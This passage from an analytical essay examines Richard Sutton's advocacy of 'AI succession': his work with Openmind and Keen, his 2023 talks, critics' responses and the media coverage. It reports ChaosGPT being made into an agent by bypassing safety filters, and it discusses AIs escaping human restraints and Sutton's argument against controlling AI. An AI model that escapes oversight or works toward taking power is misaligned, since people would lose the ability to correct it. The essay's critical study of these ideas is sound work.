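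Open publication prevents a government or company from keeping Openmind's discoveries to itself. But it doesn't ensure that everyone benefits equally, because the organisations with the most computers can do the most with a published algorithm. *The Bitter Lesson* implies this when it predicts that the methods that make the best use of computing power will win.

### Keen Technologies

John Carmack, known for programming the video games *Doom* and *Quake*, founded Keen Technologies in 2022 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn any intellectual task a human can. The company announced $20 million in funding that August. Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023) lists the venture capital firm Sequoia, Stripe's Patrick Collison and Shopify's Tobi Lütke among the investors. They committed their money a year before Sutton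 joined, so their investment is not evidence of their views on AI succession.

Amii announced Sutton's partnership with Keen on 25 September 2023. The partnership's stated goal is "a genuine AI prototype by 2030", along with early "signs of life" of AGI. The announcement doesn't mention Sutton's pay or any shareholding. He kept his posts at Amii and the university, and Clark (2023), in *Import AI 342*, expected Keen's employees to spend some time doing research with his colleagues. Sutton's speaker biography for NeurIPS 2025 lists him as a research scientist at Keen.

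The two men had similar ideas about how to build a mind. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, published some months before the partnership, Carmack predicted that the program for AGI would take only a few tens of thousands of lines of code. He reasoned that human DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information, with perhaps 40 megabytes of it for the brain. The Alberta Plan similarly calls for a design that starts simple and becomes complicated through experience. Carmack hoped to create something like a toddler, which couldn't do multiplication but could learn, and then have engineers and psychologists teach it.

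Carmack was more interested in money than Openmind's founders were. He had no plans for an early product and wanted to solve about six basic problems before spending $100 million on hardware. But he called AGI the "big brass ring", worth trillions of dollars, and thought that even a couple of percent chance of success justified the bet. Sutton had wanted donors who didn't expect a profit, but by the end of 2023 he was working with both non-profit and for-profit organisations.

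Carmack and Sutton also differed on timing. Carmack put the chance of clear signs of AGI by 2030 at about 60%, while Sutton had put the chance of human-like AI by then at about 25%. In Singapore in 2025, Sutton said that superintelligent agents would take several decades. Keen's target was a prototype, so it doesn't contradict Sutton's estimates, but it isn't his forecast of when succession will happen.

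Keen's best-documented project is a robot that plays a real Atari games console through a camera and a mechanical joystick. Carmack presented it in 2025, and Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) summarises his reasons. He thinks AI researchers have become too comfortable with "turn-based" simulations, where the game, unlike a real console, waits for the program's next move. Sutton and his colleagues make the same point in the Alberta Plan's discussion of time steps, where they write that it is sometimes better to act fast than to act well.

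### Carmack on the future of AI

Carmack has shown little interest in debating the ethics of AI. "I really stay away from any of those discussions," he said in 2022, according to eMarketer's *Startup Keen Technologies raises $20M to advance controversial AGI*. But two of his remarks in the Dallas Innovates interview resemble Sutton's views. He considered AGI "essentially inevitable" and expected enormous benefits from "welcoming artificial beings into our community of working on things". He compared this to immigration, much as Sutton has compared AIs to newcomers.

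But Carmack was describing a labour market, in which a cloud service rents out "universal remote employees" and a customer could order "five Franks today and 10 Amys". The customers would still be in charge. He also expected most people to recognise such an AI as conscious, so Sutton's enslavement problem would apply to the Franks and Amys. They might be willing workers of the kind Petersen defends, but Carmack doesn't discuss whether they could refuse a job. He called this the most mundane use of the technology, so he may expect other uses too.

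In April 2025, when Sutton was working with Keen, Carmack wrote about AI and jobs in a post that Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog. He thought it was an open question whether AI would leave more or fewer jobs for game developers, but said that refusing to use powerful tools to protect jobs was "not a winning strategy". None of these remarks is about whether AIs should take over from humans as the leading power. Carmack and Sutton said publicly that they agreed on how to create an artificial mind, but this does not imply that Carmack or his company shares Sutton's view of succession.

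### Links between the research and succession

Openmind calls the Alberta Plan the starting point of its research, and Amii, in its announcement, describes Sutton's work with Keen as advancing the same priorities. Sutton has also connected his research to his hopes for AI. According to galtay, he began the 2025 OaK lecture by saying that superintelligent agents are coming, that they will be good for the world and that reinforcement learning is the way to create them.

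Openmind has the clearest connection to Sutton's politics. He presented it in Singapore as an example of decentralised cooperation, his term for many parties with different goals working together without one authority over them. Its published research questions include how synthetic and human minds can "coexist, cohabit, and co-operate", a question that is not in the Alberta Plan. But the two could coexist under many distributions of power, including one in which humans keep most of it.

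We can only infer that the research is meant to bring about succession. The inference is reasonable for Sutton, because he wants to build such agents and expects power to pass to beings like them. It is much weaker for Bowling and Pilarski, who put their names to a single hopeful sentence about intelligence, and weaker still for Huawei, which paid for open research.

The Alberta Plan doesn't settle how much freedom its agents should have. Sutton told Kennedy-Glans in 2023 that asking whether AIs should be free or tightly controlled is "the same thing" as asking that about people. An engineer who disagreed with him could still build the base agent, give it a carefully chosen reward and keep it in a locked laboratory, although continual learning would make the agent's behaviour harder to predict.

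## The 2023 talks in Edmonton, Toronto and Shanghai

Over about six weeks in 2023, Sutton gave the talks that made "succession" his word for the future. He spoke in Edmonton on 26 May, in Toronto on 21 June and in Shanghai in July. At the time, ChatGPT had been public for about half a year, and its abilities had alarmed many AI researchers.

In March the Future of Life Institute, Sutton's host in Puerto Rico, had published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. A much shorter statement followed on 30 May, four days after the Edmonton talk. Its signatories said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI scientists and public figures signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter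 #9*. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, signed first, according to *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (Lovely, 2024), an essay in the socialist magazine Jacobin. The heads of OpenAI and other leading laboratories also signed.

Lovely also cites a 2022 survey in which nearly half of machine learning researchers saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Sutton would want to separate extinction from disempowerment, because he expects ordinary humans to lose their leading position and doesn't consider that a disaster.

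### Edmonton: tool AI and agent AI

The Edmonton talk, "Insights Into Intelligence", was the closing keynote of Amii's Upper Bound conference. Sutton had given a lecture with the same title at Stanford on 17 March, shortly before the pause letter came out, so the keynote probably started out as a lecture on how minds work rather than as a reply to the letter. In the abstract for the Stanford lecture, Sutton (2023) warned listeners that they might find some of his insights obviously true, others unproven and others "simply wrong". The recording of the keynote, Amii's *Upper Bound 2023* (2023), went online on 2 August.

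Sutton distinguished tool AI, which is powerful only when a person uses it, from agent AI, which learns from experience, adapts and overcomes obstacles on its own. He wants to build agent AI. Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* gives ChatGPT and AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as examples of tool AI.

He used the distinction to answer a common fear that tool AI will develop into agent AI by itself. "Tool AI is not Agent AI, and can't become it," he said. "It doesn't happen by chance, it takes a lot of work." The second sentence partly contradicts the first, because if the change takes a lot of work, people who do the work can bring it about.

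Within a month of GPT-4's release by OpenAI, an open-source project had already bypassed the model's safety filters and turned it into ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to "destroy humanity" and "attain immortality". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) reports that ChaosGPT collected research on nuclear weapons and posted tweets to win people over. It couldn't make workable long-term plans, hack computers or spread, so it did no damage.

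Since then, developers have trained language models to use software, make plans and carry out long tasks with little supervision, which shows that people can turn tool AI into agent AI. Sutton was right that this would take work, but companies had strong commercial reasons to do it. The resulting agents still don't learn continually in the way he wants.

Sutton answered the easier fear, that a chatbot would suddenly become an agent. Few of the people who signed the extinction statement needed to believe this to be worried. They could worry that somebody would build powerful agents on purpose, and Sutton was on stage asking for donations to help him do so through Openmind. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish, as Sutton does, between tools such as hammers and toasters and agents that act by themselves in pursuit of open-ended goals. They conclude that agents carry a special risk because people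 could give them dangerous goals.

Stuart Russell agrees with Sutton that language models differ in kind from the agents Sutton has in mind, but this doesn't reassure him. He has long warned about a machine that pursues a fixed objective too well, which he calls the King Midas problem. For example, a machine told to prevent climate change might get rid of the people who cause it. He thinks language models have made matters worse because they aren't optimizing any fixed objective. With a reinforcement learner, someone can at least read the reward function and look for the mistake.

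Earlier in the week, Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin had told the conference about GT Sophy, a program that learned to drive in the video game *Gran Turismo* through reinforcement learning and can beat human players. GT Sophy pursues a goal, but it isn't dangerous because it can do nothing outside the game. An agent with a goal becomes dangerous when it also has broad abilities and some way to use them in the world. Sutton's research aims to give agents broad abilities.

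### Agents as children

Sutton asked his Edmonton audience to think of agent AI as something that comes out of humanity, like a child, rather than something opposed to it. He said people expect that their children "might teach us something fundamental" when they grow up, and should be open to the same from AI. Moravec expressed a similar idea with the phrase "mind children".

The comparison makes one good point. Parents don't usually want children who share all their opinions, and most would be sorry to learn that their children would never surpass them at anything. Insisting that AI hold only the views its makers hold is a demand most people don't make of the next generation.

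The comparison with children is less helpful about safety. Children are born needing affection and feeling pain much as their parents do, and most of them come to care about the people who raise them. Parents don't have to specify any of this. The designers of a reinforcement learner have to choose its reward, and if they leave out something that evolution put into children, even good parenting may not supply it. Children also take nearly twenty years to grow up and end up about as strong as everyone else, so one who turns out badly can do only limited harm.

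AI could also take over while people are still healthy and want to carry on, whereas parents make way for their children because they grow old, which they would do even without children. And while parents generally decide for themselves to have a child, a few companies and laboratories would be deciding to create AI successors on behalf of everybody. According to Lovely, strong majorities in the United States and Britain said they didn't want AI at or above the human level in the rare polls that asked.

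Sutton told the Edmonton audience that fears of extinction were unfounded. "It won't be a utopia," he said. Good and bad things would go on happening, "but mostly good things", and AI might change which ones. Hinton and Bengio don't deny that most uses of AI may be beneficial, but they fear one outcome that people couldn't recover from. Whether good things outnumber bad ones gives no information about how likely that outcome is.

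### Toronto: whose values?

Four weeks later Sutton took part in a session at the University of Toronto called "Value alignment?" Its questions, according to the programme in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Absolutely Interdisciplinary 2023*, were whether AIs should be "forever aligned with human values" and whether people trust their societies, and AI, to evolve without centralised control. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics who directed the institute, moderated. The other speaker was Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google Research. According to the University of Toronto's *Researchers explore shifting AI landscape at Absolutely Interdisciplinary conference* (2023), he had said in his keynote that morning that most people believe humans have been the smartest things on Earth for some time, and that he didn't think this would remain the case.

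Sutton opened by attacking the assumption that AI systems should always share human goals. He found it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and he asked who would have the authority to say what they are. Rifat, who wrote up the session for the institute, reported that Sutton said there was no need to presume, as many people do, that letting AIs set their own goals would be catastrophic.

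Alignment raises the difficult question of who has the authority to decide what an AI should do. Suppose a care home buys a robot to look after an old man. He wants a whisky every evening, his daughter wants him to stop drinking, and the care home wants to avoid any incident it might have to explain to an inspector. The manufacturer can't work out from the instruction "align the robot with human values" whether the robot should serve the whisky. Somebody has to decide, and whoever decides for a very widely used system has a great deal of power.

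Hendrycks and colleagues, who criticize Sutton, share much of this worry. They point out that people now abhor many moral views that were once common, and that few people in the 1960s would have noticed the moral defects of an AI trained then. Fixing today's values in powerful systems could therefore stop moral progress. They also warn that governments might respond to the dangers of AI by restricting it to a trusted few, who could then keep power permanently. They propose AI that keeps updating its understanding of society's values, and democratic control over the most dangerous systems.

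Sutton's remedy was to give some AIs more freedom, but that doesn't follow from the difficulty. If human goals may not be the best ones, an AI's goals may not be either. Leaving an AI alone also doesn't remove the need for somebody to choose. The morning after the session, Sutton returned to the stage to discuss his "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a single number received over time. On that view, an AI that "sets its own goals", such as a care robot left to decide for itself, would still be choosing subgoals to serve a reward that its designers picked.

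Sutton could reply that humans are in the same position. Evolution gave people hunger, fear and the wish for company, which they didn't choose, and they still call themselves free when nobody interferes with how they act on those desires. This seems a fair answer about freedom, but it means that the designer's choice of desires matters more if the AI will be free, because nobody will be able to correct that choice later. Alignment would then be the most important work in the future Sutton describes.

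### Citizens and self-driving cars

Sutton compared the freedom he wanted for AIs to the way people live together. Humans have different goals and mostly get along, so he thought AIs could have different goals from humans without necessarily coming into conflict with them. He thought alignment didn't need to be perfect, since it isn't perfect between people. He suggested that it might be fitting in some contexts to regard AIs, in Rifat's words, "more as citizens than tools", and he asked AI researchers to think about the idea before dismissing it.

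Sutton excluded some AI, such as self-driving vehicles, from this kind of autonomy. The exception is sensible, since passengers want a car to go where they tell it. But there is more than one possible reason for the exception, and the reasons lead to different rules.

One is that a car that did as it liked could kill someone. By that reasoning, the most powerful agents should have the least freedom, the reverse of what Sutton wants. Another is that a car has a narrow job and no interests of its own, so it loses nothing by obeying. This fits his concern about slavery much better, but it would require a way to tell which systems have interests. His definition of intelligence doesn't provide one because it mentions only goals, and a driving program trained by reinforcement has a goal just as a general-purpose agent does.

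Citizenship also raises particular problems when the citizens are software. A country that gave AIs the vote would have to decide what happens if one copied itself a million times the day before an election. Prison deters people from crime partly because it takes away years of their lives, which may not deter a program with backups. These problems don't rule out some legal standing for AIs, perhaps protection from mistreatment or a right to refuse certain work, but they do suggest that full citizenship is too much for a first step.

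Sutton thought these questions had already become practical. He considered it inevitable that people would extend their abilities with technology, so a society that denied autonomy to enhanced beings would be denying it to some of its own members. This argument holds for a person with a brain implant, who was a citizen before the operation and is obviously still one afterwards. It doesn't extend to an AI that was never a person, unless the AI also has whatever gives people their rights.

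### Have smarter beings exterminated less smart ones?

Agüera y Arcas agreed with much of what Sutton said, including that it is hard to settle who decides on an AI's values. He objected to thinking about intelligence in terms of dominance, with the cleverest on top, which he called a patriarchal way of viewing the world. He thought it had distorted the debate about extinction. He said people who talk about smarter beings exterminating less smart ones forget that there are "virtually zero instances of that in the historical record".

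If extermination means a deliberate campaign to wipe out another species, he is close to right, though there are exceptions. From 1888 to 1909, the government of Tasmania paid hunters a bounty for every dead thylacine, a striped marsupial predator that farmers blamed for killing sheep. The last known thylacine died in a zoo in 1936.

If it means that the less clever species goes extinct because of the cleverer one, he is wrong. Lovely notes that humans have driven hundreds of species extinct, "largely by accident". The naturalist Georg Steller first described a sea cow in the North Pacific in 1741, and by 1768 hunters had killed them all for food. Sailors brought pigs and, unintentionally, rats to Mauritius, where the animals ate the dodo's eggs. Neither the hunters nor the sailors acted out of hostility to the species.

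These cases are relevant to AI because the usual argument for extinction risk requires only that machines have some aim, enough power to pursue it, and no particular reason to leave room for humans. They needn't hate people or want to rule them. So Agüera y Arcas may be right that dominance is a bad way to think about the danger, but the danger could be just as great.

The record is partly reassuring. Most species that live alongside humans still exist, and rats, crows and cockroaches have thrived. Species tend to survive alongside humans if they are useful, if they live on things humans don't want, or if humans decide to protect them. It's not obvious which of these would apply to humans living among superintelligent machines. The record is also weak evidence either way, since only one species has ever been so much cleverer than all the others.

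Sutton agreed with Agüera y Arcas and said his own thinking aimed at approaches that avoid dominance. That fits awkwardly with a line Hendrycks and colleagues quote from him elsewhere, "why shouldn't those who are the smartest become powerful?" Someone who wants to get away from hierarchies of intelligence shouldn't offer intelligence as a qualification for power. He might mean only that intelligence is no reason to keep someone out of power, a much weaker claim that would be compatible with what he said in Toronto.

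Rifat's list of the session's takeaways and points of agreement includes the need to move beyond dominance hierarchies and the value of rethinking the principles behind the design of AI. It also includes the observation that technological progress often looks inevitable but history is full of unforeseen downturns, so culture and individual decisions can matter a great deal. This observation seems to conflict with the talk Sutton gave next. They can both be right if succession is certain but its date and character are open. In that case, the decisions that shape its character deserve most of the attention.

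The following evening, Toronto hosted a much larger event on the same subject, the Munk Debate on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, against Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Griffiths, a journalist and the debate's organiser, interviewed all four beforehand. LeCun also expects human-level AI, but Lovely quotes him as answering Bengio, "If it's dangerous, we won't build it."

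Sutton would not have fit easily on either side of that debate. He agrees with Bengio that machines may well become more powerful than people and that people may be unable to prevent it, and disagrees with him only about how bad that would be. LeCun's assurance assumes that builders will stay in charge of what gets built, which Sutton has doubted since 2015.

### Shanghai: "AI Succession"

In July Sutton gave a talk titled "AI Succession" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. He had used the word "successors" in Toronto near the end of an argument about freedom, but the Shanghai talk was entirely about succession.

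The talk rested on the forecast that "succession to AI is inevitable". Sutton then quoted Moravec's lines about displacement and bowing out, and advised people to embrace succession and prepare for it rather than fear or resist it.

Most of the trouble the talk has caused Sutton comes from its quotation of Moravec. Lovely and Hendrycks et al. both present "could displace us from existence" as Sutton's own words, without mentioning Moravec.

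Even so, Sutton can't blame careless quotation alone. He read out a passage about the displacement of humanity and went straight on to tell his audience not to resist, so they had good reason to think that displacement was among the things they shouldn't resist. If he thought Moravec had gone too far, he should have said so then.

The forecast also does not fully support the advice. Even if AIs will inevitably hold most of the power one day, it might still be possible to delay this by fifty years, or to stop a particular company from handing over a particular power station next spring. "We should not resist succession" could mean that nobody should try to prevent the final outcome, or that nobody should oppose any step towards it. Inevitability supports only the first reading, because it can be sensible to delay something that can't be prevented, as people do with death.

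### Fear and control

Sutton's advice not to be afraid depends on his view that the danger lies in trying to control AI. In Toronto he warned against holding AI agents in an inferior position and suggested that they might eventually assert their place as successors. In 2015 he had argued that enslaved machines would become adversaries. According to the Binance post that mistook the Alberta Plan for a plan to hand over power, he told the Shanghai audience that attempts to control or stop the process are futile. Taken together, these claims imply that fear is itself a hazard, because frightened people will try to control the machines, which will make enemies of them and fail anyway.

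How good this argument is depends on two quantities, and an example with invented numbers shows how they interact. Imagine 100 powerful AIs. If people leave them free, 90 live peacefully and 10 do serious harm. Now imagine that people restrain all 100, and that the restraints turn half of the peaceful ones hostile. That makes 55 hostile AIs instead of 10:

AIs that do harm = hostile AIs × share that get past the restraints

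If one in ten gets past the controls, five or six do harm, so control has made people safer even though it made 45 new enemies. If one in four gets past, about 14 do harm, and people would have been safer leaving the machines alone. The break-even point is a little under one in five.

Sutton's argument therefore becomes stronger as AIs get better at escaping, which they presumably will as they become more intelligent. But the 10 that were dangerous from the start also become more capable. If one hostile superintelligence can cause a catastrophe, both policies fail in the example, and the only safe course is not to build such machines until somebody can tell the 10 from the 90. That was roughly the thinking behind the call for a pause. Sutton rejects a pause because he doesn't believe anyone can make it last, so his case for freedom depends heavily on his pessimism about governments.

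The example also assumes that restraint makes half of the peaceful machines hostile. Nobody knows the real figure, but it would be much lower for the willing machines Petersen imagines.

### What preparing would involve

Sutton's most practical advice in Shanghai was to "prepare", and his other talks that year partly explain what that would involve. He said that people should start thinking now about the freedom of enhanced beings, that AI researchers should take the idea of AI citizens seriously, and that scientists should work out how minds function and publish what they find. Most of this is about preparing people's attitudes. Taproot Edmonton, Rifat and Lovely do not report him proposing a law, a safety test or a timetable, or explaining what people would live on once they had become less important.

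If the managers of an electricity company expected an AI to be running the national grid within ten years and took preparation seriously, they would test the system on a small region first. They would also keep some engineers who could run the grid by hand, settle who pays if a city loses power, and decide in advance what would make them take the job back. All four measures assume that the AI might be bad at the job or bad in some other way, and three of them are also forms of control.

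It is hard to prepare for succession and embrace it at the same time. Preparing well means working out which versions would be terrible and getting ready to block them, and someone who has promised not to resist can't block them. Sutton could avoid this problem by saying that people should welcome good successions and resist bad ones. Hardly anyone would disagree with him then, and the debate would be about how to tell the two apart.

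The benefits he described in 2023 were mostly benefits to civilisation. In Toronto he asked people to celebrate AI's achievements as extensions of their civilisation's progress, and as a chance to go beyond human capabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues quote him, again from outside the Shanghai talk, describing superintelligence as an achievement "beyond humanity, beyond life, beyond good and bad". This is an odd way to recommend it, since something beyond good and bad can't be good. His modest forecast in Edmonton would have told listeners more about whether their grandchildren would be better off.

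### First reactions

The talks drew little attention at first. The University of Toronto's report on its conference, published on 12 July, covers the opening keynote and four of the sessions. It leaves out the two sessions Sutton took part in, "Value alignment?" and the one on the reward hypothesis. Those who responded to the talks, including Jack Clark in his newsletter, were mainly people already worried about extinction.

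Hendrycks and colleagues put Sutton in their chapter on malicious use, in a section on people who might deliberately release uncontrolled AI agents. They first released *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* in June 2023, before the Shanghai talk, so they must have added the lines from that talk in a later version. After a discussion of ChaosGPT, they turn to "accelerationism", which they define as the wish to develop AI as fast as possible without restrictions on its development or spread. They call this sentiment alarmingly common among leading researchers and give Sutton as their third example. The first two are Google co-founder Larry Page, who considers AIs humanity's rightful heirs, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who finds it acceptable that humans won't remain "the crown of creation", because they are part of a grander movement towards complexity.

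The quotations are damaging, but the label doesn't fit Sutton well. He didn't argue for speed in any of the three talks, and his research programme starts with predictors that adjust their own step sizes. At the end of the section, Hendrycks and colleagues name three motives for releasing powerful AIs: a desire to cause harm, an ideological belief in acceleration, and a conviction that AIs should have the same rights and freedoms as humans. The last is much closer to what Sutton argued in Toronto. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that decent people might share this motive when they predict that users will grow attached to chatbots and demand rights for them.

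They are right that a benevolent motive wouldn't make the release any safer. They also recommend that developers show that an AI poses minimal risk of catastrophe before making it open source, which would affect Sutton directly because Openmind promises to publish all its results. The early steps of the Alberta Plan would easily pass such a test, but a finished agent of the kind Sutton hopes for might not.

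Lovely's essay, published in January 2024, quotes the Shanghai talk and a 2015 talk in which Sutton asked his audience to suppose that "everything fails" and AI kills everyone. Sutton asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life in the universe. When Lovely questioned him, Sutton said, "Biological extinction, that's not the point." He said the light of humanity, meaning its understanding, intelligence and "our consciousness, if you will", could "go on without meat humans".

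This is the clearest reply Sutton gave to his critics in those two years, and it changes his defence. In Edmonton he had suggested that fears of extinction were unfounded. Now he said that extinction would matter less than people think. He can consistently believe both, but his reassurance about the risk is harder to rely on once he has also played down the harm.

The reply also depends on consciousness, which Sutton mentions only briefly. A machine could have understanding, and intelligence as he defines it, without feeling anything. If humanity's successors were like that, they might achieve many of their goals, but no one would be there to enjoy it, and it would be strange to call this the light of humanity. Sutton therefore needs a reason to expect the machines to be conscious. Even if they are, the survival of consciousness in general is no consolation to the particular people who die.

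Lovely groups Sutton with the "AI boosters", along with the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks AI will improve everything people care about as long as governments don't stifle it with regulation. Both men oppose tight control of AI. But Andreessen promises humans a golden age with AI at their service, while Sutton told his Edmonton audience not to expect a utopia and doesn't want AI to be anyone's servant.

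Bengio gave the harshest response when Lovely asked him about Page and Sutton. "What they want, I think it's playing dice with humanity's future," he said, and he thought it should be a crime. When Lovely asked what exactly he would outlaw, Bengio said building AI systems that "could overpower us" and that are designed to pursue their own interests.

Such a law wouldn't apply to most of Sutton's work. A program that learns to predict its sensor readings can't overpower anyone. The law could apply to the later stages, because an agent that maximizes its own reward throughout an unending life arguably has self-interest by design, and Sutton hopes it will become more intelligent than people. Prosecutors would have to show that a system "could overpower us" before it had done so, and researchers disagree about how to measure that.

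Bengio has compared the ban he wants to the ban on cloning humans. That precedent is encouraging because the ban has held so far, even though many laboratories in many countries have the skills to attempt cloning. This counts against Sutton's claim that independent actors make a technology impossible to forbid. But companies have less incentive to clone humans than to develop AI. Nobody stands to earn trillions of dollars from human cloning, and a company that gave it up would not lose those profits to competitors.

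## The Turing Award and attention to Sutton's views

Bengio already had a Turing Award when he said that what Sutton wanted should be a crime, but Sutton had not yet won one. On 5 March 2025, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which gives the award, named Sutton and Andrew Barto the winners for 2024 "for developing the conceptual and algorithmic foundations of reinforcement learning" (ACM, 2025). They share a $1 million prize funded by Google.

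ACM called temporal-difference learning Barto and Sutton's most important contribution. It also credited them with policy-gradient methods, which improve an agent's policy directly, and with a textbook that brought thousands of researchers into the field. ACM listed AlphaGo, a robot hand that solves a Rubik's Cube, and ChatGPT among the successes of reinforcement learning. It included ChatGPT because OpenAI used reinforcement learning in a second phase of training to bring the model's answers closer to what people expect. Sutton has since spent much of his time in public arguing that language models like ChatGPT are a dead end.

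The announcement contains nothing about whether AI is dangerous, who should hold power in future or what will become of humanity. ACM lists 21 press stories about the award, and none of their headlines mentions succession. Most report only the prize, but three are about danger. In the Financial Times and Verge headlines, the winners warn about AI, while in the headline from the Canadian technology site BetaKit, Sutton calls the people who warn about it "out of line".

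### What the winners said about danger

The warning in the Financial Times was mostly Barto's. heise online's *Turing Award winners warn against current AI developments* quotes him as saying it is bad engineering to release software to millions of people without safeguards. He compared it to building a bridge and simply letting people use it. According to heise, both men were worried about companies racing to release powerful but error-prone models. In Slashdot's summary, *Turing Award Winners Sound Alarm on Hasty AI Deployment* (2025), Sutton's most distinctive remark was that the companies' talk of artificial general intelligence was "hype".

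In BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers "out of line"*, Sutton said that "the concerns are overblown" and that he disliked the term "AI safety". He most feared that people would make AI a scapegoat for the world's problems, and he was disappointed that other researchers were helping them do it. He said, however, that he wouldn't work on military AI.

The headlines contradict each other less than they seem to, because a person can believe both that companies release unreliable chatbots too quickly and that nobody needs to fear extinction. But Barto and Sutton differed about who is at fault when a chatbot misleads someone. Sutton told BetaKit that people should worry about believing what ChatGPT tells them, but he blamed "people being gullible" rather than the technology.

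Reporters disagreed about Barto's view of the larger risks. Axios' *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners* (2025) says both men think current fears are overblown. The Associated Press also interviewed them together, but in its story, which ran as Inquirer's *AI pioneers win computer science's top prize* (2025), Barto disagreed with Sutton on this point. The second account fits Barto's own words better. He told the Associated Press that people have to be "cognizant of potential unexpected consequences", and even his hopeful remark to Axios was conditional on people taking enough care.

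The Associated Press story also came closest to mentioning succession. Its last sentence says that Sutton embraces a future with beings more intelligent than today's humans, "an idea sometimes known as posthumanism". Sutton told Axios that he saw a chance to bring new "minds" into the world without biological evolution, and called this "a pivotal moment for our planet". Unless they knew his 2023 talks, readers of either article would hardly have guessed that he expected these minds to take over the leading position from humans.

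*A Rewarding Line of Work*, a longer article in ACM's magazine, Communications of the ACM, also doesn't mention AI succession. In it, Sutton predicts that people will figure out AI over the next few decades and says that it may be "the greatest intellectual advance ever". He also says he will probably give his share of the prize money to Openmind.

### Invitations and audiences

Organisers invited Sutton to speak about power and machines long before he won the Turing Award. The Future of Life Institute did so in 2015, and hosts in Toronto and Shanghai followed in 2023. In *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), Amii billed Sutton's May 2025 lecture at its Upper Bound conference as his first large public presentation since the award. He had already given the closing keynote there two years earlier.

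The prize is more likely to have helped bring about Sutton's invitation to the National University of Singapore. His lecture there in June 2025 drew close to 600 people to the hall and over 4,000 to the livestream, according to NUS News. It was part of a series for the university's 120th anniversary, and the two AI lectures before his were by Bengio and Yann LeCun, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton. An organiser choosing a third speaker might well have looked for another laureate. But the university may instead have wanted three famous AI researchers who disagree with one another, in which case Sutton would have qualified without the prize.

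These are respectable audiences for an academic, but there are no comparable figures for his earlier lectures to show whether his audience grew. No one seems to have archived monthly view counts for the 2023 recordings either, which would have shown whether people went back to them after the award.

Patel introduced Sutton as the father of reinforcement learning, the winner of the 2024 Turing Award and the author of *The Bitter Lesson*. Sequoia Capital's introduction in 2026 included all of these except the award. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 2026, the laboratory director Daniela Rus told a packed hall that Sutton had been "a consistent and provocative voice on the big questions in AI". Sutton then lectured on how to build an agent. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) attributes his recent notoriety to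 his criticism of large language models.

### How much of the coverage is about succession?

Fifteen articles and podcast episodes published since June 2025 give a rough idea of the attention Sutton's views have received. They include coverage of his visits to Shanghai in September 2025 and July 2026, and of the company he founded in 2026.

Reports of Sutton's speech on his first Shanghai visit differed in emphasis. China Daily presented it as a lecture on learning from experience. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) put fear in the headline and reported his claim that certain organisations stoke it because they benefit. Later that month, a podcast, AI Fire Daily's *The AI Nobel Winner Who Says ChatGPT Is A Dead End* (2025), mistakenly called him a Nobel winner, presumably because people call the Turing Award the Nobel Prize of computing.

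The sample has five articles from a single week in July 2026. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) covers the new company. The other four are Chinese reports from that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference. The ifeng technology desk led with Sutton's description of today's AI as weak and unreliable, and ScienceNet led with his wish for AI that develops as a baby does. Jin Yezi (2026), of the financial outlet Yicai, led with the question of when learning from experience will have its ChatGPT moment. A short Sina News item was about whether an AI can die. Sina's transcript of a Beijing forum records a June 2026 debate between Sutton and the anthropologist Xiang Biao.

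Sorted by main subject, the fifteen look like this.

| Main subject | Number | Items |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs and how AI should learn | 9 | China Daily, Patel, AI Fire Daily, The Tech, Constantin, ifeng, ScienceNet, Jin, Sequoia Capital |
| Succession | 3 | Price's *Wall Street Journal* essay (excerpted by Slashdot), Landymore, Sina's forum transcript |
| Both in roughly equal parts | 1 | NUS News |
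| Something else (fear of AI, death) | 2 | Shanghai Municipal Government, Sina News |

About three times as many items cover learning as cover succession. Moving just two items from the first row to the second would make the ratio seven to five. Landymore's article is also a follow-up to Price's essay, so the two are hardly independent. And this is a convenience sample, collected with succession in mind, so the true share of succession coverage is probably smaller than one in five.

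Six of the fifteen headlines mention a prize, including one that wrongly credits him with a Nobel. Five of those six are from the seven reports of events in China, so the title "Turing Award winner" seems to matter more to editors there. Only one of the six, on the debate in Beijing, is mainly about succession, while three are about learning. If the prize has drawn attention to his views, it has mostly been to his criticism of chatbots.

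### Did the prize cause the attention?

Price's essay on "cheerful apocalyptics", people in AI who would not mind if machines replaced humanity, is the most prominent article about succession in the sample. It mentions the award, but Price first came across Sutton's view "a couple of years ago", when somebody reposted it on X. That was around 2023, before the award. His quotations come from a new interview, not from old clips that he looked up because Sutton had won. The newsletter Turing Post, which has no connection with the award, had quoted Sutton on "our successors" in about autumn 2023, citing his algorithms as his credentials.

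Price also wrote about others with such ideas, including Larry Page, and asked the computer scientist Jaron Lanier how common the ideas were. In a New Yorker essay in March 2025, the month of the award, Lanier had written that he kept hearing at AI conferences that parents become too committed to the human species. He told Price that few people believe this but that they hold positions "of great influence". Journalists had reasons to write about the subject in 2025 regardless of Sutton's prize, and he was an obvious person to contact because he says publicly what others reportedly say in private.

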